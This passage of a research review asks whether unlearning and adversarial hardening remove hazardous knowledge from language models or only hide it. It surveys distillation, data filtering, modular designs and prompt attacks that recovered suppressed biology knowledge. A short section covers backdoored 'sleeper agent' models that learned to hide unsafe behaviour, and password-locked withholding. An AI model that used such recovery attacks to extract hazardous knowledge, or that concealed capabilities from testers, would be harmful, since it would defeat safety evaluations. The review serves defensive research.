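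A second experiment is closer to unlearning. Jain and colleagues trained models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists. They compared these models with a control that had never been trained on stories with twists. One of the three fine-tuning methods reduced twists to 12% of stories, matching the control. The researchers then retrained all the models to write twists. After 30 steps, the models that had previously learned twists used them in 56% or 44% of their stories, depending on the learning rate of the earlier fine-tuning, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, compared with 44%. The control caught up by 3,000 steps.

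None of these models went through hardening, so the experiments show only what fine-tuning does when nobody attacks the result. They make it plausible that a network could easily learn a wrapper when hardening begins.

Some evidence also links small weight changes to hidden knowledge. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch as a control. They made the classifiers unlearn a set of untypical pictures, such as odd-looking aeroplanes, until accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%. Further training on the retain set, which contained none of those pictures, brought accuracy on them back to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods, while the control stayed at 50%. The distance a model's weights had moved from the original predicted how well it resisted this recovery, and methods that deliberately increased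 that distance resisted better.

This fits the toy model, in which the nearby solution leaves the facts in place. However, distance from the original model doesn't by itself prove erasure, because a model can also move far in weights that have little to do with the forgotten data. A model far from the original also isn't necessarily close to a retrained one. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied paths between models' weights along which performance stays good. Their results for straight-line paths suggest that most approximate unlearning methods produce models that work differently from retrained ones.

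### When erasure is the smaller change

Training tends to favor small changes, but this is not guaranteed, and the toy model can be adjusted so that erasure is the smaller change. To withstand attacks of up to size $\kappa$, the gate has to move from −1 to −$\kappa$, a distance of $\kappa - 1$. Erasing $n$ facts takes a change of $3\sqrt{n}$. Erasure is therefore the smaller change when $\kappa$ exceeds 4 for a single fact, or 31 for 100 facts. This suggests that hardening should be more likely to erase a few isolated facts than a whole subject such as virology.

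The comparison also depends on the optimiser. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, which most language model developers use, rescales the steps so that weights with small gradients move nearly as fast as weights with large ones. With Adam, each fact in the toy model would lose about 2 units of strength while the gate moved by 2, leaving each fact at about 1. A probe could still find the knowledge, but most of its strength would be gone. This is probably the most serious objection to the toy-model version of the argument.

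If the model also needs the gate for facts it has to keep, shutting the gate increases the retain loss, while erasing the 100 facts still takes a change of size 30. But with 20 retained facts, training could rebuild those facts outside the gate with a change of size $3\sqrt{20}$, or about 13, and then shut the gate. A shared gate therefore favours erasure only when the retained knowledge is too large, or too entangled with the forgotten knowledge, to move with a small change.

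An attacker who can change the weights can move $s$ directly. If the attacker's budget is small, the developer can compensate by lowering $s$ further. If the attacker can move $s$ as far as necessary, no setting is safe, and only erasure satisfies the objective. This second case is the best argument for training against simulated fine-tuning, as TAR does. But a fine-tuning attack has a limited number of steps and relies on gradients. With the smooth gate at $s = -10$, the gradient on $s$ is about 0.014, more than 4,000 times smaller than at the start of hardening. The attacker's steps would barely change $s$, even though all the facts would still be behind the gate. Something similar could explain why TAR's simulated attackers struggled to reduce their training loss.

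A comment under Roger's blog post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes an extreme case, in which a model withholds hazardous information unless the prompt contains a password, and fine-tuning without the password can't recover it. Every test without the password would indicate removal, although the information must still be in the weights because the password unlocks it. If the developer then used the same method without a password, there would be reason to worry that the information remained even if nobody could extract it. The comment calls robustness to a well-resourced fine-tuning attacker hopeless, so it treats such a model as a hypothetical danger.

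Developers can also make removal the easier option. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* does this during the original training by keeping the knowledge from a source, such as the Harry Potter books, in a separable component called a sink, which the developer can later switch off. In the toy model's terms, all 100 facts then sit in one place and can be removed in a single easy step.

Another option, tested by Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Erase or Hide?*, is to add a penalty to the unlearning loss whenever training strengthens the neurons that suppress a forgotten answer. They unlearned facts about celebrities from Llama-3.2-3B, retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of those facts, and asked about the others. Accuracy on the others recovered to 48.1% after plain gradient difference, but to only 14.8% with the penalty. These models weren't hardened, but the penalty made the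 forgotten facts much harder to recover, so the usual unlearning objective can be met either by removing knowledge or by hiding it.

### Classifiers trained to defeat an adversary

The best-documented precedent comes from research on fairness. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to process tweets without encoding the race, gender or age of their authors. An encoder $h$ turned each tweet $x$ into a vector. A classifier $c$ used the vector for a main task $y$, such as predicting whether the tweet was positive or negative, while an adversary tried to read the protected attribute $z$ from the same vector. Training pursued two goals at once:

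$$\min_{\text{adv}}\; L\big(\text{adv}(h(x)), z\big), \qquad \min_{h,\,c}\; L\big(c(h(x)), y\big) - L\big(\text{adv}(h(x)), z\big).$$

The encoder learned to prevent the adversary from predicting the attribute, even as the adversary kept learning. By the usual measure this worked, because the adversary's accuracy hovered around 50%, which is chance for an attribute with two equally common values.

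Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors. It had the same architecture and data as the adversary, but it did better than chance every time. The last column of the table adapts the recovery ratio, using an encoder trained without an adversary as the original.

| Main task and attribute | New classifier, ordinary encoder | New classifier, adversarially trained encoder | Above-chance accuracy that survived |
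|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

The training did reduce the leak, and stronger adversaries often reduced it further. With five adversaries at once, accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. But no configuration ended the leak in every setting, and with ten adversaries the encoder couldn't learn its main task at all.

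A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019), weakens some of these results. It tested the new classifiers for gender and age on other collections of text. Accuracy mostly fell to within three points of chance, which suggests that the classifiers had picked up quirks of one sample. The same was largely true of encoders trained without an adversary, so there may have been little general information about gender or age to remove. Barrett and colleagues didn't retest race, but Elazar and Goldberg had already tried tweets that the encoder had never seen, and accuracy on race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Barrett and colleagues describe their findings as separate from the original paper's main claim, that adversarial training doesn't always remove what it targets.

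Later work on removing concepts from a model's internal vectors also found that some classifiers could recover what others missed. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) prevented the family of nonlinear classifiers it trained against from recovering gender, but other nonlinear classifiers still could. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), small neural networks scored at chance on an encoder's vectors, while a support vector machine scored around 80%. After the researchers compressed the vectors into fewer dimensions, the neural networks scored about as well as the support vector machine, which shows that the original vectors had contained the information in a form the networks couldn't easily use.

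The important similarity between these experiments and hardened unlearning is that the attacker in the training loop failed while a fresh attacker succeeded. But they differ in other ways. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder had to discard information present in every tweet it received, whereas an unlearned model has to lose information stored in its weights. Their encoder also learned its task alongside the adversary, so the experiment doesn't test whether training from a pretrained model tends to make small changes. Finally, reading an attribute from a vector is easier than getting a model to write out a correct answer.

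Some unlearning methods are much closer to this design. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes PRISM, which trains a probe to tell harmful activations from safe ones under adversarial perturbations, then pushes harmful activations into the region the probe classifies as safe. The paper objects that this moves activations across the probe's decision boundary without identifying and removing the sensitive information in them. Elazar and Goldberg's result is a good reason to take the objection seriously and to train a new probe on any model hardened this way.

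### Backdoors that survive adversarial training

The other precedent comes from language models with backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the "Sleeper Agents" experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the unsafe behaviour instead of losing it.

This resembles concealment in unlearning because training against attacks narrowed the conditions under which the model showed the target behaviour, and testers without the trigger would have thought the model was safe. But Hubinger and colleagues had planted the behaviour together with its trigger before adversarial training began, and an unlearned model doesn't start with such a trigger. The target was also a habit rather than a body of facts. Even with backdoors, adversarial training doesn't always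 lead to concealment, since Sheshadri and colleagues weakened one with latent attacks without using its trigger. The precedent is best read as proof that adversarial training can teach concealment, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in unlearning.

### Hardened models under a different attack

If hardening only conceals knowledge, a hardened model should withstand the attacks it trained on and fail badly against other kinds. Image generators are a clear example. *BARRIER* (2026) compares methods for stopping Stable Diffusion from producing nudity, using three attacks that try to bring the concept back. Of these methods, AdvUnlearn and STEREO use adversarial training, while BARRIER's own method doesn't.

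| Model | Success of UD attack | Success of RAB attack | Success of CCE attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| AdvUnlearn (hardened) | 3.4% | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| STEREO (hardened) | 4.2% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| BARRIER (not hardened) | 37.9% | 16.8% | 13.7% |

AdvUnlearn looks nearly perfect against two attacks but fails against the third, CCE, which even the unhardened method resists much better. CCE can't simply have supplied the missing concept, or it would have worked on STEREO as well. STEREO's results are compatible with removal, but also with concealment that happens to withstand all three attacks.

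O'Brien and colleagues test this more directly in language models. One of their models combines circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations on forget text, with latent adversarial training at six layers. They then fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, as a customer with no interest in biological weapons might. The protection wore off quickly, with or without the latent training. Models that had never read the filtered biology text gained nothing from the same fine-tuning, so the articles can't have taught the answers. This meets the definition of concealment, at least for this method. The latent training covered perturbations to the activations but not changes to the weights, so the result doesn't show that a model hardened against fine-tuning would fail in the same way.

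## The case that only weights that never held the knowledge are free of it

A third position holds that good behaviour is no evidence of removal as long as a model's weights descend from weights that held the knowledge. On this view, only models that never learned the material can safely be called free of it. The position rejects the assumption, shared by people who think hardening removes knowledge and people who think it conceals it, that the right kind of further training could remove the knowledge and that a good enough test would confirm the removal.

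Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, but only some of them lack the knowledge. As in the toy model, training that starts from a model that has the knowledge tends to stop close to where it began, and a tester who sees only the outputs can't tell whether the final weights still hold the knowledge.

### Copying a model that never knew

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this under better conditions than any real unlearning method has. Unlearning methods normally have to approximate how a model that never held the knowledge would behave. The researchers trained such a model and used its actual outputs as the target.

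They began with two small language models of the same design, each with 100 million parameters. One read a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. The other, which they call the oracle, read only the English, so it serves as a never-trained control for Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi_{\text{oracle}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{oracle}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

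This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two models give the same probability to every possible next token. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. For comparison, the researchers also trained a student that started from random weights to copy the same oracle on the same text.

The divergence fell almost to zero for both students, so their outputs nearly matched those of a model that had never seen Korean. The researchers then retrained the two students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result at each point. The student that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it, while the student that had started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's pace.

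A second version used 300-million-parameter models and arithmetic. The oracle was trained on addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division, and the results followed the same pattern. Copying the oracle took 1,000 steps, as many as the original training, so brief copying alone doesn't explain why the old skill survived.

This counts as concealment, though what survived may be less than full knowledge of Korean. The attacker supplied plenty of Korean text, so the old weights may have kept only features that make the language easier to learn. Such features aren't the same as a stored set of facts, although the difference hardly matters to a developer worried about misuse.

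### What copying implies for hardening

The loss itself helps explain why something stays behind. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi_{\text{oracle}}(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Once the student matches the oracle, $\pi_\theta$ can replace $\pi_{\text{oracle}}$, and each term in the sum becomes $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The probabilities always add up to one, so these terms add up to zero. The loss then stops changing the weights, whatever they still contain.

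None of the students went through hardening, but the same reasoning applies to hardening against prompts, which adds hostile prompts to the inputs on which the outputs have to look right. If the outputs look right on all of them, the loss no longer changes the weights, and the copying experiment shows that a model can reach that point with its old abilities still easy to recover.

Hardening against latent perturbations also requires the outputs to look right when an attacker disturbs the activations. Lee and colleagues didn't test this kind of hardening, so their result doesn't show whether the extra requirement is enough to remove knowledge. TAR goes further because its objective measures what the model does after more training, which is where the two students differed. The argument from outputs alone therefore doesn't rule out that TAR removes knowledge.

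Their comparison included one hardened method, the sharpness-aware one. It lost much of its protection as the relearning attack grew from 40 steps to 500, as did a method that adds noise to the model's internal representations of the forget set.

### How much of the old model has to go

The random student suggests a remedy. A developer can unlearn by any ordinary method, which gives a model that behaves well but may still hold the knowledge, and then distil that model into a new network that learns only from its teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers every time, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

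The teacher's outputs must reveal little of the knowledge it still holds. In the arithmetic test, the MaxEnt teacher solved 1.3% of the forgotten problems and 80% of the retained ones. The RMU teacher solved 6.8% and 62%, and distillation helped its student less. A hardened model might make a better teacher because its outputs reveal less, but the experiments used only unhardened teachers.

Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

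$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind that normally initialises a new network, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. With both at 1, the student is a new network. The student then copies the unlearned model until it regains 95% of its performance on the retain set, or until it has read the whole pretraining set once. More damage gave more resistance to relearning and took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute.

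That is a modest saving in compute, and it doesn't count the compute used to train the first model. UNDO saves much more on labelling, because filtering requires somebody to sort the entire pretraining set, whereas UNDO needs labels for about 0.01% of it, enough to run the initial unlearning. Developers who already distil their large models into smaller ones could add the unlearning step with little extra compute.

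UNDO is also the best evidence against the strongest form of the third position, which holds that weights can never lose what they once held. In the main comparison with other methods, $\alpha$ was 0.6 and $\beta$ was 0.1, so the student started with the old weights scaled to 40%, plus noise scaled to 6%. All its weights came from weights that had held the knowledge, yet its resistance to relearning came close to that of filtering.

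The noise mattered little, and shrinking the weights could work as well. Multiplying every weight by the same number destroys no information, since anyone could divide by it again. If shrinking led to removal, the removal must have happened during the repair, when the student relearned what its teacher showed and didn't recover the rest. So if a model was made from weights that held the knowledge, there is reason to suspect that the knowledge is still there, but no proof.

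The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, a mild version of UNDO slowed relearning of the WMDP material across seven kinds of attack, but it lowered scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar tradeoff between robustness and general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, because the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

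### Filtering the text before training

The most direct way to get weights that never held some knowledge is to leave it out of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest test of this with a matching unfiltered model, training models with 6.9 billion parameters. To build the filter, they had a language model pick out key terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. The stricter version discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version, used only in the last stage of training, passed such documents to a small classifier that could keep harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the total compute, and neither version measurably harmed unrelated abilities.

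Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model without the relevant knowledge can still score well. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other language models had guessed correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also made a set of 1,076 questions on which the model rates each answer separately and never sees the choices together. The filtered models scored at chance on this second set.

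The main attack fine-tuned the models on the papers in the forget set for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as any model with only a post-training safeguard. The attack was large by the standards of the field, but its token count was less than 0.06% of the 550 billion on which each model trained, so the result doesn't show that the filtered models would stay ignorant after a more determined attempt to teach them the subject.

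The comparison included circuit breaking, both alone and in the version hardened with latent adversarial training. Neither filtering nor circuit breaking won everywhere.

| Attack | Defence that held up better |
|---|---|
| Sixteen example questions and answers in the prompt | Circuit breaking, with or without latent training |
| An optimised string of tokens in the prompt | Filtering, on average |
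| Latent perturbations, multiple-choice questions | Circuit breaking with latent training |
| Latent perturbations, answers rated separately | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | Filtering |

The hardened model withstood perturbations like those in its training better than the filtered model did, but only on multiple-choice questions. It did much worse against fine-tuning, which its training had not included, whether on hazardous biology or on Wikipedia.

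However, O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because it is resource-intensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found it weak against fine-tuning and damaging to fluency. They also regard circuit breaking with latent training as similar to TAR, except in what the attacker may change. That difference is crucial to the question of removal, so these results don't show how a filtered model would compare with one hardened against fine-tuning.

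Latent perturbations raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, even though these models had almost no hazardous knowledge to reveal. The increase would have looked like recovered knowledge without a second test, in which the models had to rate each answer separately and the same kind of attack failed. The perturbations had probably taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

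Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the training text, hoping to make the hazardous facts harder to learn. Scores on the hazardous questions often went up instead. The false information couldn't have taught the model the right answers, but training on text that sounds like biology may have made it better at guessing them.

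### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

With filtering, each training run produces one model that lacks the filtered knowledge. Two designs from 2026 aim to get the same result from a single run by letting the model learn everything while steering chosen knowledge into parts that the developer can later delete or switch off.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their version gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds several small modules to each MLP layer of the network, the layers that do much of the work of storing facts. Each module belongs to one subject, such as virology, and the layer's output is

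$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the large shared part and is always on. The other $E_i$ are the subject modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. On virology text, the shared part and the virology module predict the text together. The training step always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. On ordinary text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well whichever modules are present. Deleting the virology module after training should then remove most of the model's virology knowledge.

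The paper measures a model's knowledge of a subject by a compute ratio, which is the fraction of a normal training run an ordinary model needs to predict that subject equally well. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the subject as well as one trained normally on all the data. The clearest numbers come from a small test on children's stories, in which models were meant to lose certain topics and were then attacked with a short round of fine-tuning on those topics.

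| Method | Compute ratio on forgotten topics | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered data | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM with modules deleted | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt, without hardening | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for filtering are high because stories on different topics have much in common. GRAM was almost indistinguishable from filtering before and after the attack, while the model that underwent unlearning after training recovered almost completely.

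In a further test, Roland and colleagues came close to testing the third position directly by varying how often text on the forgotten topics changed the shared weights. After the attack, the model's ratio on those topics was 0.78 when the text never changed the shared weights and 0.97, close to MaxEnt's, when it always did, even though the developer had deleted the same modules in both cases. How much an attacker could recover depended on how much the surviving weights had been allowed to learn. Full separation also reduced general ability somewhat, lowering the ratio on ordinary stories from 0.97 to 0.90.

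The realistic test used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language standing in for specialised code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, and the attack mostly reversed MaxEnt's unlearning. A simpler design did comparably well. It trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and adds a small set of removable weights for each subject, so the frozen weights are never trained on the forget text. This was a weaker test of resistance than the attack on the filtered biology models, because the attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject, hundreds of times less text.

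In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal was more thorough in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. A large model with its virology module deleted may hold more knowledge of virology than a small model that kept its module.

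*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* divides knowledge much more finely. Its sinks, the removable components described earlier, can isolate each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles in a 1-billion-parameter model. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons, and each article uses a fixed random selection of 100 from the pool, because giving every article its own neurons would make the model enormous. An average sink neuron therefore serves about 75,000 articles, but two articles typically share only one or two sink neurons per layer.

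The shared neurons in this design can learn a fact that appears in only one article, but they mostly don't, because training on every other article also changes them and interferes with the fact. The article's own sink suffers far less interference and learns the fact first. Once the sink can predict the fact, the shared neurons get no further training signal to learn it, and whatever they had learned of it fades. Facts that appear in many articles keep getting reinforced and end up stored in the shared neurons.

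With the target article's sink off, the model matched one retrained without the article. It lost facts found only in that article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere and facts the retrained model could infer from its other knowledge. NPO and gradient ascent, both without hardening, damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones. On the Harry Potter books, optimised prompts extracted no more from the model with its sink off than from a model never trained on them. Fine-tuning undid ordinary NPO unlearning within ten steps.

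These tests switched the sink off by routing text through a different one, which leaves the old sink's weights in the file. That is enough for a closed model, but anyone with a copy of the weights could switch the sink back on. Before releasing the weights, a developer would have to set the old sink's neurons to zero, which would also damage a little of what the model had stored there from other articles.

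Both designs complicate the claim that only weights that never held the knowledge are free of it. In GRAM's main tests, text on the forgotten subjects updated the shared weights between 30% and 50% of the time, and in the Wikipedia model every article updated them. The shared weights left after removal had therefore been trained on at least some of this text, yet under attack they behaved much like weights that had never been trained on it. A more defensible claim is that removal is believable when the model had separate weights to store the knowledge from the start of training.

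### The price of never learning

With all these methods, a developer must decide what to remove before training begins. That works for a known danger such as virology, but not for one discovered a year after release. A developer who relies on filtering would then have to train the model again, and *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* leaves open how to handle a removal request that doesn't match any of the sources defined at the start. Unlearning after training, hardened or not, can respond to a new request within days. UNDO also allows a late decision, but it uses most of the compute needed to train a new model.

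The cost of filtering grows with the number of versions a developer needs. A company that wants to offer virology knowledge only to vetted laboratories, and cybersecurity knowledge only to security firms, would have to train a separate model for each combination. Roland and colleagues compare five such versions, which take five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. GRAM is still experimental, and they say that Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied it to its production models. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the instruction training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

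A more basic difficulty is that filtering removes only text that has been labelled for removal. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the training data and treated the unlabelled half as ordinary text when filtering. The filtered model reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the forgotten subjects. GRAM reached only 0.60 on the same data, with a small loss of general performance. Its modules had already begun to specialise on the labelled text, and they seem to have absorbed most of the related unlabelled text too. However, the labels were hidden at random, while real labelling errors probably cluster in the documents that are hardest to recognise, such as a chemistry paper with an unexpected military use. Nobody knows whether the modules would also absorb those documents.

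"Never held the knowledge" is usually an approximation. Imperfect filtering leaves some of the forbidden material in the training text, so the claim that the model lacks the knowledge again rests partly on tests of its behaviour. Filtering also seems to suit some targets better than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that another group's models, trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any text.

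A model whose weights lack the knowledge can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. This is consistent with the claim that their weights lack the knowledge, since the abstracts contained the answers. But it limits how much safety filtering provides, because a model connected to a search engine can look up what its developers filtered out.

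Circuit breaking did badly against fine-tuning but was useful here. Models with this defence failed to answer even when given the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text regardless of its source. Adding it to a filtered model also improved resistance to example questions in the prompt and to latent perturbations. But an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract defeated every combination the researchers tried.

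## Whether hardened models resist prompts they were not trained against

If hardening removes knowledge, a hardened model should be unable to give the forgotten answer no matter what a user types. Prompts are a good test because the main hardening methods don't train against hostile ones. LAU and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturb activations instead, and TAR simulates fine-tuning. Prompts are also the main threat to a closed model, since its users usually can't change anything else. LAU's developers found that their method reduced leakage under hostile prompts but didn't eliminate it. Independent researchers have since tested TAR and a combination of RMU with LAT, but not LAU.

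### Rewording the question

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions, using models from the Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B families. They assumed an attacker who can see a model's output and the scores behind it, but not its weights, and who knows which subject the developer tried to remove.

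Some prompts put irrelevant filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before the unchanged question. Others restated the question as a conversation or a poem, removed its technical terms, replaced them with placeholder letters, or translated it into another language. The researchers also showed some models five example questions first, which recovered little.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only model on which all eight methods were tested. The last column is accuracy on tinyMMLU, a 100-question sample of the general-knowledge test MMLU.

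| Method | Hardened against | Original questions | Best result from ten rewordings | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Fine-tuning | 27.1% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| RMU with LAT | Latent perturbations | 30.0% | 31.7% | 50.1% |
| RMU | Nothing | 27.3% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Circuit breaking | Nothing | 32.4% | 32.7% | 58.5% |
| PB&J | Nothing | 32.3% | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| Gradient difference | Nothing | 27.4% | 28.8% | 45.6% |
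| RepNoise | Nothing | 25.3% | 26.8% | 37.2% |
| ELM | Nothing | 32.5% | 54.7% | 58.1% |

Both hardened models resisted the reworded prompts, but so did five of the six unhardened ones, and plain RMU did slightly better than RMU with LAT. The test is therefore no evidence that hardening caused the resistance. The rewordings may be too weak to defeat most unlearning methods.

The exception was ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which uses no attacker in training and instead trains a model to respond to the forgotten subject as a model that never learned it would. On Zephyr, Hindi filler text raised ELM's accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%, which gives a recovery ratio of 78%. The same filler raised the accuracy of four other ELM models to between 47% and 59%.

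Jang and colleagues did not test their prompts on a model that had never learned the material. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so a prompt that made such a model favor long answers could look like a partial recovery of knowledge. That might explain the 47% on Mistral, but not the 57.3% on Zephyr. With the same filler, every other method in the table stayed below 33%, so the filler probably doesn't raise multiple-choice scores in general. It contains no biology, so the correct answers most likely come from the ELM model's weights.

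Nobody has explained why Hindi filler works. Jang and colleagues suggest that how the model splits the text into tokens may disrupt the suppression it has learned. The language alone isn't enough, since translating the questions themselves into Hindi left ELM on Zephyr below 30%.

The hardened models may also have resisted partly because they were damaged. Jang and colleagues raise this possibility for both models, citing their low scores for general knowledge. But those scores come from only 100 questions, so each has a standard error of about five points. Che and colleagues, who released the Llama models in the table, ran the full MMLU on the best version from each method. RMU with LAT scored 60% and plain RMU 59%, so adding LAT did little extra harm. TAR scored 54%, and on a test of written conversation it scored 0.12, against 0.78 for the original model. Damage is therefore a convincing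 explanation for TAR's resistance, but a doubtful one for that of RMU with LAT.

### Looking behind the answer format

A model could retain the knowledge and still fail a multiple-choice test if it refused to choose or wrote gibberish instead of a letter. Jang and colleagues checked for this using the model's logits, the numerical scores it gives to every possible next token. They counted whichever of the four letters had the highest score as the model's answer, regardless of what it wrote. If bad formatting were hiding the knowledge, the scores should favour the right letter even when the written answer was unusable.

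Zephyr with RMU seemed the most likely to have knowledge hidden by unusable answers. It gave a properly formatted answer to only 37% of the original questions, and 39% of those answers were correct, well above chance. On the remaining questions, its highest-scoring letter was correct 25% of the time, which is chance, so the scores gave no evidence that the unusable answers concealed knowledge.

The 39% is harder to interpret. RMU may have scrambled those questions less thoroughly, or they may have been easier to guess. Testing a never-trained control on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

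Formatting can also create the appearance of recovery. One Hindi translation of the questions raised RMU's share of correct written answers from 14.3% to 17.6%, but accuracy according to the scores stayed at 30%. The translation had mainly led the model to answer with a single letter more often. Jang and colleagues argue that this explains many recoveries reported in earlier research.

On the original questions, ELM formatted about nine in ten answers correctly, and both its written answers and its letter scores were right about 30% of the time. It seemed to lack the knowledge by either measure, yet the knowledge came back when filler was added to the prompt. Letter scores can show that a model isn't withholding an answer it has already worked out, but not that it would fail to work out the answer from a different prompt.

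### Strings optimised to work on any question

Rewordings are mild attacks because nobody adjusts them to the model's weaknesses. Che and colleagues used stronger ones. Three of their five prompt attacks searched automatically for a string of tokens that raised accuracy, the fourth used another language model to write and revise the string, and the fifth used a hand-written prompt. Each string had to work across all the questions. None of the defences included training against these attacks.

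The best attack raised accuracy from 26% to 34% on plain RMU, from 32% to 39% on RMU with LAT, from 28% to 29% on TAR, and from 24% to 38% on ELM. The original model also rose, from 70% to 75%, although it had no suppressed knowledge to recover, so a good attack string can add several points just by helping a model take the test. Most of the seven-point rise on RMU with LAT could have the same cause. Even so, LAT added almost no protection, since plain RMU rose by eight points and finished lower.

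The same RMU model with LAT reached 64% under the strongest attack on its activations or weights, so its resistance to prompts was poor evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

Some evidence suggests that hardening protects against kinds of attack it was not trained against. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that sharpness-aware training, which hardens a model against small changes to its weights, also makes it more resistant to jailbreak prompts. This would be expected if the training had weakened the knowledge itself, but a block that only conceals the knowledge might also survive many prompts if it survives small changes to the weights.

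The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data can serve as controls that never learned the subject. Models with circuit breaking resisted example questions in the prompt better than these controls did. A model that had only lost the knowledge should score about as well as the control, because it could use the same hints from the examples. A model that scores lower than the control is probably blocking the subject.

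### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

The highest leak rates come from attackers that revise a prompt when it fails. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst used such an attacker on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 biographies, then used several methods to make it forget two of the authors, who are the subjects of 40 questions.

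None of the methods was hardened. The researchers attacked only the four that fine-tune the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a version of NPO that needs no reference model) and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers). They left out the other two, which only alter the model's input, because those did badly on ordinary tests as the forget set grew.

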